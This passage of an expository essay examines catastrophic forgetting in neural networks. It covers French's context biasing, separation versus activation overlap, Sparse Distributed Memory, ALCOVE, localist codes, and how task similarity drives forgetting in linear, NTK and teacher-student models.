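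Changes to the weights below the hidden layer may have contributed too. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) argues that sparse representations reduce forgetting in linear models, which learn only the weights for a given set of features, but are less useful in nonlinear networks. French's network was nonlinear, and learning the mavericks changed the weights that produced the hidden patterns, so even well-separated patterns could have shifted.

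### Context biasing

French's new method, context biasing, separates patterns without limiting how many units each item may use. The training program stores the correct answer and the hidden pattern of the previous item. When the next item arrives, the network first takes an ordinary backpropagation step. The program then compares the two correct answers and calculates d, the fraction of output units on which they differ, and moves each hidden activation away from its value for the previous item:

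- if A_new ≥ A_previous, the target is A_new + dβ(1 − A_new)
- if A_new < A_previous, the target is (1 − dβ)A_new

The biasing coefficient β was usually 0.5 or 0.2. As in sharpening, an extra backward pass from the hidden layer to the input then adjusts the weights towards the target pattern.

Suppose the previous item had the pattern (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the new one has (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5), and their answers are opposite, so d = 1. With β = 0.2, the target for the new item is (0.40, 0.68, 0.60, 0.60). One-unit sharpening would lower the last two units to 0.40, whereas context biasing raises them because they were not below their previous values. This keeps more of the layer in use. The average difference from the previous item's pattern grows from 0.05 to 0.145, but activation overlap falls only from 0.50 to 0.475.

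If the two answers are the same, d is 0 and the rule changes nothing. Unlike sharpening, context biasing therefore depends on whether sharing units is likely to do harm. Items that need the same answer can keep using the same units, so what the network learns about one can still help with the other.

On the voting records, standard backpropagation spread the two parties' patterns well over the layer but did not separate them well. Context biasing with β = 0.2 did both, and relearning time fell by more than 50%. The networks also learned the original 50 members somewhat faster, which French attributed to reduced interference during learning. Part of the drop in relearning time may therefore again come from faster learning.

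This result comes from one data set, which French chose because sparse representations had failed on it. One preliminary experiment also makes it unclear how the method works. French presented all the Republicans first and then all the Democrats, and relearning times stayed about the same. With a single output unit, d is 0 whenever two consecutive members belong to the same party, so the rule would have acted only where the sequence switched parties, at most a couple of times in each pass through the data. Either a few separating steps are enough, or something else in the procedure helped.

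In a related method, prototype biasing, which French had presented at the 1993 workshop, a second network learned a typical hidden pattern, or prototype, for each correct answer. Training pulled the hidden pattern of each new item towards the prototype for its answer. It also pushed the pattern away from that of the previous item, by an amount that depended on how much their answers differed. According to *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, this also gave distributed, well-separated patterns and significantly less forgetting. Context biasing keeps the push away from the previous item but uses no prototypes.

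### Is separation a new explanation?

French concluded from the voting records that overlap had been the wrong thing to measure. Separation between representations was "a very good predictor" of forgetting, and greater separation meant less forgetting. High separation implies low overlap, but not the reverse. The two had changed together in the earlier experiments, so overlap appeared to be responsible when separation was the "actual cause" of the improvement. Within three years, French had amended the 1991 claim, concluding that reducing overlap was not always enough to reduce forgetting.

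The 1994 paper gives no formula for separation. One simple choice is the average difference between the two activations at each hidden unit, as in the last row of the table above. For any two activations a and b, the difference is a + b − 2 min(a, b). Averaged over the layer, this gives

separation = (mean activation of A) + (mean activation of B) − 2 × (activation overlap)

On this definition, separation depends on both overlap and total activity. When total activity is constant, separation rises exactly as overlap falls, so the two measures give the same predictions. Their predictions differ when a method such as sharpening also changes the layer's total activity.

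The formula also explains the asymmetry French noticed. At any unit, the smaller activation plus the difference between the two activations equals the larger activation, which cannot exceed 1. Overlap and separation therefore add up to at most 1, so a separation of 0.9 limits overlap to at most 0.1. Low overlap does not guarantee high separation, however, because both are low when almost every unit is off in both patterns.

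But separation defined this way does not always track interference either. Suppose that, in a layer of ten units, A fully activates only the first unit and B only the second. Their separation is 0.20, hardly more than the 0.18 of the sparse pair in the table. But their dot product is 0, so training on B does not change the output for A (setting aside an output bias), whereas in the sparse pair the output for A changes by half as much as the output for B. The dot product of A and B, divided by that of B with itself, ranks all three pairs correctly by interference as long as the hidden patterns stay fixed.

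Separation therefore looks more like a better measure of French's original mechanism than a rival to it. In both accounts, a new item damages an old one by changing the weights of active units they share. Separation captures some of what activation overlap did not measure, namely how concentrated the sharing was and how much other activity could support the old answer.

French's later writing does not treat the two as rivals either. The 1997 paper describes French's earlier methods as separating representations and also lists them among techniques for reducing overlap. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review by French (1999), says that forgetting was "largely" a consequence of overlap, a weaker claim than the one French made in 1991. The review says that sharpening worked as long as there were not too many patterns to learn. It also leaves open whether every model that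 forgets gradually must separate its representations in some way.

*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) suggests that neither measure is sufficient alone. It used a small artificial system in which the experimenters knew the true features of the data and could vary how much the features' representations overlapped. The features most vulnerable to forgetting were those that the network represented weakly and with high overlap. Features that it represented strongly enough stayed comparatively stable, even when they shared space with others.

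French changed his remedy more than his explanation between 1991 and 1994. In 1991 he wanted each item to use only a few hidden units, but in 1994 he wanted representations to be spread over as much of the hidden layer as possible while staying as close to orthogonal as they could.

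## Is there a best point between distributed and local representations?

French's first experiment suggested that using two of the eight units was best, between the extremes of one unit per item and the whole layer, but the results on the voting records made this less certain. French's other evidence for a middle ground came from Sparse Distributed Memory and ALCOVE. In both models the modeller sets the amount of overlap directly, and so can calculate the effects of too little or too much.

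### Sparse Distributed Memory

Kanerva (1992), in *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models*, describes the memory as a three-layer network whose hidden units are the storage locations. Each location has a fixed, random address of 1,000 bits. An input activates every location whose address differs from it by at most a set number of bits (450 in the version French describes). Each location holds 1,000 counters, one for each bit of a string. To store a string, the memory updates the counters in every active location, adding 1 where the string has a 1 and subtracting 1 where it has a 0. To recall the string, it adds up the active locations' counters for each bit and outputs a 1 wherever the total is positive.

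Kanerva's main example stores 10,000 strings in a million locations, with about 445 locations for each string. Any two strings share only 0.2 locations on average, but with 10,000 strings stored, the locations summed to recall one string hold 445 copies of it and about 2,000 copies of other strings. Recall still works because the 445 copies are identical, whereas the others come from unrelated strings and largely cancel out.

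With M locations, T stored strings and a fraction p of the locations active for each string, Kanerva estimates the ratio of signal to noise as

ρ = √( pM / (1 + pT(1 + p²M)) )

At a ratio of 3, about one bit in 700 is wrong, and at a ratio of 1, about one in six. The table applies the formula to a memory with a million locations.

| Locations per string | Locations two strings share on average | Ratio with 10,000 strings | Ratio with 100,000 strings |
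|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| 171 | 0.03 | 7.9 | 3.0 |
| 368 | 0.14 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

This memory has a best point, far from both extremes. Kanerva derives the best fraction of locations to use for each string as p = (2MT)^(−1/3), where M is the number of locations and T is the number of strings stored. With a million locations, this gives 368 locations per string for 10,000 strings and 171 for 100,000. Storing eight times as many strings halves the best number. The 1,000 locations in French's description would be ideal for only 500 strings, but the peak is broad enough that 1,000 locations also work well for 10,000 strings.

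Using too few locations leaves some inputs with no active location, a problem separate from interference. The addresses are random, so the number of locations close enough to an input to be activated varies by chance. If the average is one, more than a third of inputs activate none.

Some overlap also helps the memory generalize. In one of Kanerva's demonstrations, the memory stored nine copies of a 256-bit picture of a circle, each with 20% noise. Given a tenth noisy copy as a cue, it returned a cleaner circle. Given that output as the next cue, it returned a nearly perfect circle, though it had never stored a clean one. An ordinary computer memory, which Kanerva treats as the special case where every possible address has its own location, could not have done this.

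Sparse Distributed Memory is weaker evidence about forgetting, however, because it doesn't learn from errors. Its contents are a sum, and the order of storage doesn't affect that sum provided no counter reaches its limit. Overlap therefore makes recall noisier for both old and new strings, but it cannot produce the selective loss of old material that makes forgetting catastrophic in backpropagation networks. Part of the memory's stability comes from its learning rule, and Kortge had blamed the learning rule for forgetting in backpropagation networks. Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, also point out that fixed random addresses prevent the memory from modelling real-world data effectively.

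### ALCOVE

Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, describes a network that does learn from its errors, so it is closer to the networks French wanted to repair. ALCOVE sorts stimuli into categories. Each stimulus is a point in a space whose dimensions might be size and brightness, and the main version of the model has one hidden unit at the position of every training example. In its simplest form, the activation of hidden unit j is

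a_j = exp(−c Σ_i α_i |h_ji − x_i|)

where x_i is the stimulus's value on dimension i, h_ji is the unit's position on that dimension and α_i is the attention the model gives to it. The constant c, the specificity, sets how steeply activation falls with distance. Training changes the attention strengths and the weights from the hidden units to the categories, but the hidden units stay where they are.

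Suppose the model has two training examples, A and B, a distance of 1 apart, and attention is fixed at 1. With c = 1, A produces the hidden pattern (1, 0.37) and B produces (0.37, 1). The dot products of these patterns show how much a training step on B moves the output for A. The table compares this with how strongly A's unit responds to a new stimulus half a unit away from A.

| Specificity c | Shift in A's output, as a share of the shift in B's | Response of A's unit to the new stimulus |
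|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.01 |

This is the trade-off French had in mind, with a single number, c, controlling both sides of it. Raising c from 1 to 3 cuts the interference to less than a sixth of its earlier value, but cuts the response to the new stimulus only to a little over a third. A middle value works well here because the stimuli the model must keep apart are further from each other than those it should treat alike. If A and B were as close together as A and the new stimulus, no value of c could separate A from B without also separating A from the new stimulus.

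Attention can separate them in some cases. Kruschke's example has four stimuli at the corners of a square, with the two on the left in one category and the two on the right in the other. The model learns to attend more to the horizontal dimension and less to the vertical. If the sides have length 1 and c is 1, each stimulus at first activates its neighbours' units at 0.37. If attention then shifts from 1 on each dimension to 1.8 on the horizontal and 0.2 on the vertical, activation rises to 0.82 for the neighbour in the same category and falls to 0.17 for the neighbour in the other.

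ALCOVE can thus increase overlap where sharing helps and reduce it where sharing does harm, much as French later tried to do with context biasing. It does this without moving towards either the distributed or the local end. However, attention can stretch the space only along the dimensions the modeller has supplied, not diagonally. Kruschke defends this limit as realistic, since people also find categories with a diagonal boundary harder to learn.

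### How many units should each item use?

For backpropagation networks, French based the choice of k, the number of units to sharpen, on a counting argument. If exactly k of n hidden units are active for each item, the number of possible patterns is

C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!)

French suggested choosing the smallest number of active units, k, that gives more possible patterns than there are items to learn. A larger k would add unnecessary overlap. The 1991 network had eight hidden units and learned twelve items, including the one it learned last. One active unit gives only 8 patterns, while two give 28, so the rule gives k = 2, which was also the best setting in the experiment.

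Average overlap alone would have pointed to k = 1, where two random patterns share k²/n = 1/8 of a unit, against half a unit for k = 2. What differs is how the sharing is distributed:

| Two items chosen at random | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share no active unit | 7 in 8 | 15 in 28 |
| Share one of their two units | – | 12 in 28 |
| Have identical patterns | 1 in 8 | 1 in 28 |

Partial sharing of active units causes some interference, but if two items have identical patterns, no set of output weights can give them different answers. Moving from one active unit to two increases partial sharing but makes identical patterns less common.

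Having enough patterns does not guarantee that every item gets its own. If twelve items each took one of the 28 patterns at random, the chance that all twelve were different would be about 6%. French's rule therefore relies on training to separate the patterns of items that need different answers.

The best k rises with the number of items. With eight hidden units, the rule gives k = 1 for up to 7 items, 2 for 8 to 27, 3 for 28 to 55 and 4 for 56 to 69. No value of k gives more than 70 patterns. When the number of items is unknown, French proposed sharpening about log n of the n hidden units, because David Willshaw had found that a distributed memory can avoid crosstalk if the number of active units is proportional to the logarithm of the total. This suggestion is too loose to test on a network with only eight hidden units, because the natural logarithm gives 2 and the base-2 logarithm gives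 3, and the network had taken more than three times as long to relearn with three-unit sharpening as with two-unit sharpening.

The counting rule fails on the voting records, which are a better test. With ten hidden units and 60 members to learn, including the mavericks, the rule gives k = 3, because two active units allow only 45 patterns and three allow 120. But sharpening fewer than four units had made relearning slower than standard backpropagation. The rule does even worse if members of the same party can share a pattern, because the network then needs far fewer than 60 patterns and the rule gives k = 1.

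Kanerva's formula for Sparse Distributed Memory also has the opposite trend from French's rule, with the best number of active units falling as the number of items grows. A layer of eight units has few distinct patterns, so storing more items requires more active units per item. A million locations provide about 500 billion patterns with only two active at a time. Noise from other strings limits this memory instead, and it grows with the number of locations each string uses. Applied to Kanerva's 10,000 strings, French's rule would give one location per string, at which recall barely works. The best point in one system is therefore little help in finding the best point in another.

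### Does less overlap cost generalization?

In 1991 French called the trade-off between forgetting and generalization "inevitable". He argued that a network generalizes best when as much information as possible is used to produce the answer. Sharpening forces the input through a bottleneck and loses some of it. French had not yet measured this loss.

Lewandowsky disputed the claim at the 1993 workshop, with a theoretical analysis and several simulations. According to *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, he concluded that semi-distributed representations could greatly reduce interference without weakening generalization, but only with some methods. He thought sharpening was safe because it made the final weights more robust and didn't change the hidden units' response surfaces (how each unit's activation varies over all possible inputs). Methods that narrowed the response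 of fixed hidden units did impair generalization. Raising the specificity in ALCOVE also narrows the response of fixed hidden units, and the calculation above is consistent with his conclusion that this impairs generalization.

Lewandowsky and colleagues found that sparse hidden patterns barely changed the overall activation of the output units, and inferred that generalization would be unaffected. French replied in 1994 that overall activation was the wrong quantity to look at. His objection is sound, because the outputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same total activation but can stand for opposite answers.

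French then gave two examples of what a network loses when its hidden patterns are sparse. The first network has six inputs, two hidden units and three outputs, and must learn to turn 110000 into 100, 001100 into 010, and 000011 into 001. A standard network learns this easily. But if one-unit sharpening allows only the hidden patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), the network has two patterns for three items and cannot learn them all.

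This example shows a limit on capacity, because the network fails even on the items it trains on. It also shows a weakness in the counting argument. C(n, k) does not count intermediate activations, which the standard network uses to learn three items with two hidden units.

French's second network has eight inputs, three hidden units and five outputs. It learns to map 11110000 to 10000, 00111100 to 00100, and 00001111 to 00001, using a different hidden unit for each. The second and fourth output units are off in all three target outputs. Their incoming weights become strongly negative, so according to French they stay off for any new input. French concludes that the sharpened network's output is only "3-dimensional", while a standard network would give a five-dimensional response and could tell more inputs apart.

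The comparison overstates the difference. Any network with three hidden units computes all its outputs from three numbers, so its five outputs can vary in at most three independent ways, with or without sharpening. All-or-none patterns do, however, rule out intermediate responses. The new input 00110000 shares two active bits with each of the first two training patterns, so a standard network could produce a blend of their outputs. A network restricted to three hidden patterns must produce one or the other. Whether the blend would be better depends on the task, and French's example doesn't specify correct outputs for new inputs.

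As French describes the dispute, it was about accuracy on unseen inputs with known answers, but neither side had measured this. French could have tested it with the voting records by having the networks predict the party of members left out of training, though the 1994 paper reports only training and relearning times. French showed that extreme sparseness must eventually do some harm, but not that every reduction in overlap does.

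Research on insects gives independent reasons to expect fully local representations to have drawbacks. Flies store odor memories in the mushroom body, a brain region where each odor activates a small fraction of about 2,000 cells. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, a review, points out that with one cell per odor, a fly could represent only 2,000 odors and would miss an odor whenever its cell failed to respond. Overlap also helps a fly recognize the same odor on different occasions and treat similar mixtures alike. The review suggests that a sparse but not extremely sparse code balances these needs against the need to tell odors apart.

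### Catastrophic remembering

A network can also generalize too well. Sharkey and Sharkey (1995), in *An Analysis of Catastrophic Interference*, used formal analysis and simulations to show that interference can disappear entirely when the training items all follow a rule the network can learn. To learn the rule, the network needs either a representative sample of items or enough successive sets of them. New items that obey the rule then produce little error, so they change the weights very little.

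The drawback is what they call catastrophic remembering, in which the network can no longer distinguish items it has learned from items it has not. If an encoder network like Ratcliff's learns enough patterns, it may learn the general rule "copy the input". It then reproduces every pattern almost perfectly, including those it has never seen, and so classifies all of them as familiar. Such a network scores almost perfectly on the usual measure of retention because it reproduces the old items, but it is useless as a recognition memory.

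Sharkey and Sharkey found the opposite pattern in networks that fitted each part of the data separately. These networks could tell old items from new ones, but further training easily disrupted them. This result concerns how a network divides up its inputs, so it doesn't directly contradict French's claim that items with separate hidden units are safe. It does add a requirement that French's scale leaves out, which is that a recognition memory must distinguish old items from new ones. A setting that lets a network keep old items and cope with new ones may not let it tell them apart.

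Their own solution, the Hebbian Autoassociative Recognition Memory, is essentially a look-up table built as a neural network, not a compromise between distributed and local representations. They prove that it avoids both interference and the loss of discrimination. It needs a lot of memory, but they report that it needs no more than the other solutions they compared it with. For pure recognition, then, a semi-distributed network has no obvious advantage over a look-up table, so the argument for using one has to rest on generalization.

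### The localist objection

Defenders of localist models doubt that a middle ground exists. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems*, defines a model as localist for some type of thing, such as words or faces, if every familiar example has at least one unit that responds to it more strongly than to anything else. Other units may respond too, and several units may stand for the same example. The definition is meant to make "semi-distributed" no more meaningful than "semi-pregnant", since a model either meets the condition or does not.

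Page's condition is looser than the usual notion of a local representation, in which no two items share a unit. A unit for one's great-aunt can still count as localist if it responds quite strongly to a picture of one's grandmother because the two look alike. Page therefore argues that recordings of graded, overlapping responses in monkeys' face cells do not show that the brain's code for faces is distributed.

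French grouped ALCOVE and Sparse Distributed Memory together as semi-distributed, but by Page's definition the exemplar version of ALCOVE is localist. Each of its hidden units sits at the position of one training example and responds most strongly to that example, whatever the value of c. A nearly full Sparse Distributed Memory is not localist, because its locations are either on or off and each is on for many strings.

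The objection is right about the label, but it doesn't undermine French's mechanism. ALCOVE is still localist when its units respond broadly, yet training it on one example then shifts its output for another by 65% or 89% as much as its output for the trained example. Whether a unit responds most strongly to one item therefore doesn't determine how much damage training will do.

Localist codes also raise a problem for French's premise that generalization depends on distributed ones. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) trained recurrent networks to repeat lists of words. A recurrent network feeds its hidden activity back into itself, so it can hold earlier words in memory. Each word combined one of ten opening sounds, one of ten vowels and one of ten closing sounds, giving 1,000 possible words. Networks trained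 on 30 words recalled lists of those words but failed badly on new ones, while networks trained on 300 recalled new words very well.

Bowers and colleagues examined the hidden units and found that the networks that generalized had learned localist codes, and that sparseness was not the critical factor. They checked that the codes were localist by removing single units and measuring the effect on recall.

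A code can be local for one kind of thing and distributed for another, which makes the result less paradoxical than it sounds. Bowers and colleagues describe an earlier, hand-built model of reading aloud that has dedicated units for letters and their sounds. It can pronounce a made-up word such as "blap" because it already has units for the word's letters, which it also uses for familiar words. Each word activates several of these units and shares them with other words, so the code is local for letters but still has the overlap between words that supports generalization.

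### More than one scale

French's scale from local to distributed combines several properties that need not change together. Bowers and colleagues distinguish sparseness, which is how few units respond to an item, from selectivity, which is how few items a unit responds to. If T items each use k of n units, the average unit responds to Tk/n items. A very sparse code can therefore still be unselective if it represents enough items.

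As a Sparse Distributed Memory fills, it goes from highly selective to hardly selective at all, even though its sparseness and the average overlap between two strings stay the same. In French's version, every string activates about 0.1% of the locations, however many strings the memory holds. When it holds 100 strings, about nine in ten of the locations that a string uses are used by no other string. When it holds 100,000, each location is used by 100 strings on average.

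Sparseness alone also doesn't determine overlap. In a layer of eight units, the patterns 11110000 and 00001111 each use half the layer but share no units, while 11000000 and 10100000 each use only a quarter of it but share one. Choosing k sets only the sparseness. Forgetting can depend more on which units each item uses and whether items that share units need the same answer.

Even the link between distributed codes and generalization depends on what each unit responds to. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compares two models of how brain cells might respond to colour and shape. In one, each cell responds to a random mixture of colour, shape and the combination of the two, and the cells' joint activity distinguishes many conditions but generalizes poorly. In the other, cells respond only to what the task requires, and their activity generalizes well but distinguishes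 fewer conditions. The random mixtures would count as highly distributed on French's scale, so he would have expected them to generalize better.

The best density may also depend on what a network has to learn. Classic theories of the cerebellum held that its many granule cells use a sparse code, which is optimal for learning to tell random stimuli apart. But recordings have found dense activity across these cells, so *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to other kinds of task. French's eleven associations and Kanerva's random strings are both close to the case where sparse codes are best according to the classic theories, since the items have little in common that a network could usefully share. The voting records don't fit that case, because members of a party tend to vote alike.

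## Do more similar tasks cause more forgetting?

Forgetting grows with task similarity when similar inputs need unrelated or conflicting answers. On French's account, this is because similar inputs tend to produce similar hidden patterns, so training on one does more damage to what the network learned for the other. If the answers also become more alike as the inputs do, forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity.

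### Two inputs and a linear learner

A very small model shows both outcomes. It has one layer of weights, w, which all start at zero, and its output for an input x is the dot product w·x. It first learns to output y₁ for the input x₁, and then y₂ for x₂. Both inputs have length 1, so their dot product, c, is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 when the inputs are orthogonal and 1 when they are identical.

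1. To fit the first input, the delta rule sets the weights to y₁x₁.
2. With these weights, the output for the second input is cy₁, so the output error is e = y₂ − cy₁.
3. To remove that error, the delta rule adds ex₂ to the weights.
4. This moves the output for the first input by ce, away from the correct answer.

The squared error on the first input is therefore c²(y₂ − cy₁)².

Suppose c is 0.6 and the right answer for the first input is 1. After learning the first input, the learner outputs 0.6 for the second. If 0.6 is the right answer, the weights don't change and the learner forgets nothing. If it is −1, correcting the error of −1.6 lowers the output for the first input by 0.96, from 1 to 0.04.

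The average error over many such pairs depends on how the answers are related. If they are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of (y₂ − cy₁)² is 1 + c², and the expected error on the first input is

c²(1 + c²)

This rises steadily with c. Now suppose that one random linear rule produces both answers, so that y = u·x for a vector u whose components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Each answer still has variance 1, but the average of y₁y₂ is now c. The average of (y₂ − cy₁)² becomes 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c², and the expected error on the first input is

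c²(1 − c²)

The two factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when they are equal. Forgetting peaks at 0.25, when c² is 0.5 and the cosine is about 0.71.

Both results are special cases of one formula for the expected error on the first input, c²(1 − 2ρc + c²), where ρ is the correlation between the two answers. The table gives this error for three kinds of answer.

| Cosine c | Unrelated answers (ρ = 0) | Answers from one linear rule (ρ = c) | Identical answers (ρ = 1) |
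|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.47 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every column has the same factor c², which comes from overlap, because correcting the output for the second input also changes the output for the first. The columns differ in the size of that correction. When one rule covers both inputs, learning the first also reduces the error on the second, and the more similar the inputs are, the less error is left to correct.

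An untrained learner outputs 0 for everything and has an expected error of 1. When the answers are unrelated and c exceeds about 0.79, a learner that has mastered the first input and then the second has a higher expected error than this on the first input. Barnes and Underwood's word lists, which paired the same syllables with new adjectives, resemble the bottom row of the second column. French's mavericks, who voted like one party but belonged to the other, are a worse case. With identical inputs and opposite answers (ρ = −1), the expected error is 4.

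### Similar inputs that need different answers

Hiratani derived the same formula for whole tasks in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (2024). In the model, a few hidden random numbers generate each example. One matrix turns them into the input and another turns them into the correct answer. The second task has its own two matrices, each correlated to a chosen degree with its counterpart in the first. This correlation is called the feature similarity, c, for the input matrices and the readout similarity, ρ, for the answer matrices. After a linear network learns the two tasks in turn, its average error on the first is c²(1 − 2ρc + c²). According to Hiratani, the case ρ = 1 matches a result in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024).

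If the readout similarity ρ is fixed, forgetting can peak at an intermediate input similarity only when ρ is above about 0.94, because the slope with respect to c, 2c(2c² − 3ρc + 1), is otherwise never negative. At any lower fixed value, forgetting increases until the inputs are identical. Even at ρ = 1, the peak is only 0.0625. A high peak like the one in the third column of the table requires the answers to become more similar as the inputs do.

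Similarity between inputs therefore affects forgetting differently from similarity between answers. New inputs with familiar answers (c = 0, ρ = 1) cause no forgetting, while familiar inputs with unrelated answers (c = 1, ρ = 0) leave the network with twice the error of an untrained one on the first task. Familiar inputs with unrelated answers also make the second task harder at the start, because the network still gives the first task's answers, which are wrong for the second.

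Hiratani tested these predictions on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, using a nonlinear network with one hidden layer. The network learned to output a random transformation of each digit's four-bit binary code. Shuffling some of the pixels reduced feature similarity, and changing the transformation reduced readout similarity. As predicted, retention stayed high when only the pixels changed and fell below the untrained level when only the transformation changed. The intermediate peak in forgetting was less robust. It appeared when readout similarity was close to 1 but disappeared after long training.

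Many continual-learning studies use shuffled-pixel tasks as a benchmark. Hiratani points out that, by this theory, shuffling pixels is one of the less harmful kinds of task change, so a method that does well on these benchmarks may do badly when familiar inputs need new answers. Animals may also struggle when familiar inputs need new answers. Hiratani cites a 1999 study by French and Ferrara that reported catastrophic forgetting in rats learning to estimate time.

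### From activation overlap to gradient overlap

In a network with several layers, an item's effect on the weights depends on more than its hidden pattern. For any input, it is possible to list how much the output would change if each weight in the network increased slightly. This list is the gradient of the output. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients. A small training step on B moves the output for A by approximately

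Δo_A = r e K(A, B)

where r is the learning rate, e is the output error on B and K is the kernel.

If training changes only the output weights, the gradient is the hidden pattern, and the kernel is the dot product of two hidden patterns, which French's measure approximates. If training also changes the weights below the hidden layer, the kernel gains a second term. For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, the kernel is then exactly the two-part expression derived earlier from changes in both layers. The kernel extends French's idea from shared active units to all the weights two inputs share.

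Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, used the kernel to compare whole tasks. The gradients of a task's examples span a set of directions in the space of all weights. Their overlap matrix compares the main directions of one task with those of another, and its singular values (the amounts by which it stretches or shrinks) are the cosines of the angles between the two sets. For two tasks, the change in the old answers is a product of three things:

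- how widely the old task's gradients spread along each direction
- the overlap matrix
- the output errors at the start of the new task, rescaled for each direction

With one example per task and gradients of length 1, the overlap matrix is the single number c. For a network that starts at zero and has no penalty on large weights, training on the second task changes the old answer by c(y₂ − cy₁), as in the two-input model.

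Doan and colleagues conclude that forgetting increases as two tasks align. Their formula supports this only if the output errors stay the same size. They note that when the old network already predicts the new task perfectly, there is nothing to learn and so no forgetting. In the one-rule case above, greater alignment shrinks the errors, and beyond a cosine of 0.71 the smaller errors outweigh the increase in overlap, so forgetting decreases.

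The main test compared training methods on 15 tasks made by rotating MNIST digits. Some of the methods project weight changes away from old gradients. Methods with a lower maximum value in the overlap analysis lost less accuracy on the first task by the end of the fifteenth. This supports the role of overlap, but it doesn't show how forgetting varies with similarity, because the test didn't compare more and less similar tasks.

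The analysis also assumes that the kernel never changes. This is a good approximation for extremely wide networks, in which each weight moves so little that the gradients stay almost the same (called "lazy" learning). A network with a fixed kernel is a linear learner with a very large number of fixed features, so the theory doesn't cover how networks learn new features. Doan and colleagues found that the kernel stopped changing after one task on a set of tasks built from small colour photographs, but kept changing steadily on the MNIST tasks. The assumption was therefore less realistic for their main test, which used the MNIST tasks.

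### Overlap that matters and overlap that doesn't

Two tasks can share many features without conflicting over any of them. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2025) illustrates this with an animal that has to respond "left" or "right" to mixtures of odours. A second task might share only odours irrelevant to the response, share the relevant odours and keep the rule, or share the relevant odours and reverse the rule.

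Shan and colleagues developed a theory of very wide, deep networks that use the same output weights for every task. In a simplified version with fixed hidden weights, the error on the first task's training examples after learning the second is

F = 2(γ_RF − γ_rule)

Here γ_RF, the relevant-feature similarity, measures how much the tasks' shared features matter to their answers, and γ_rule, the rule similarity, measures how similarly the tasks use those features. Forgetting is small if both similarities are low or if both are high and nearly equal, and large if the tasks rely on the same features but apply different rules.

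With one example per task and answers of 1 or −1, γ_RF is c²(1 + c²)/2 and γ_rule is c³ times the product of the two answers. Substituting these into the equation gives the two-input formula again. Relevant-feature similarity therefore measures how much forgetting unrelated answers would cause, and rule similarity measures how much of that forgetting a common rule removes.

Shan and colleagues built tasks from photographs labelled 1, −1 or 0 so that they could vary each kind of similarity separately. They changed how many images two tasks shared, how many of the images labelled 1 or −1 were shared, and how often the labels flipped. Forgetting after the second task followed the difference between γ_RF and γ_rule and did not depend on the total overlap between the tasks' features. This narrows French's thesis considerably, because activation overlap includes every shared active unit, whether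 or not it contributes to the answer.

The formula covers only two tasks. Shan and colleagues found that, in longer sequences, tasks with similar forgetting at first could later differ greatly in forgetting.

### Networks that learn their features

A network can also change its hidden units when the task changes. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) studied this by training one network, the student, to imitate two others, the teachers, in turn. Each teacher had fixed weights and a single hidden unit. The student had two hidden units, so it could in principle learn both tasks perfectly. It used the same hidden units for both tasks but separate output weights for each. Task similarity was the cosine between the two teachers' hidden weights.

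Lee and colleagues derived equations for the student's average error and checked them against simulations with 10,000 inputs. The student forgot most when the teachers were moderately similar. With unrelated teachers, it forgot nothing for a while, then forgot a little. With identical teachers, it forgot quickly at first but then recovered and settled at a fairly low error.

The student can forget a task even while repeating it, because it begins the second task with new output weights that don't yet fit the old hidden units. Correcting the resulting large output error disturbs those hidden units. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* provides evidence for this explanation from image classifiers. Training only the new output weights for up to five epochs, before training the rest of the network, reduced forgetting and hardly affected performance on the new task.

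Lee and colleagues contrasted their peak with Doan's result and named the fixed kernel as the key difference between the two studies. A fixed kernel rules out the reorganization of hidden units seen in the student, but it doesn't rule out a peak. The two-input learner has fixed features and still shows a peak when a single rule produces both answers.

In much wider networks, they varied feature and readout similarity separately. For most fixed values of one, forgetting peaked at an intermediate value of the other. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two were about equal. In Hiratani's model, by contrast, forgetting is worst when feature similarity is high and readout similarity is low. The separate output weights probably explain much of the difference, because a student that keeps its old output weights can use the same features for a new purpose without directly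 overwriting the old answers.

The results also depended on when forgetting was measured. Maximum forgetting was lowest when the tasks had unrelated features and identical readouts, but forgetting at the end of training was lowest when the tasks were identical. Two experiments could therefore differ on which tasks cause the least forgetting just because one stopped earlier.

### Reusing old units or recruiting idle ones

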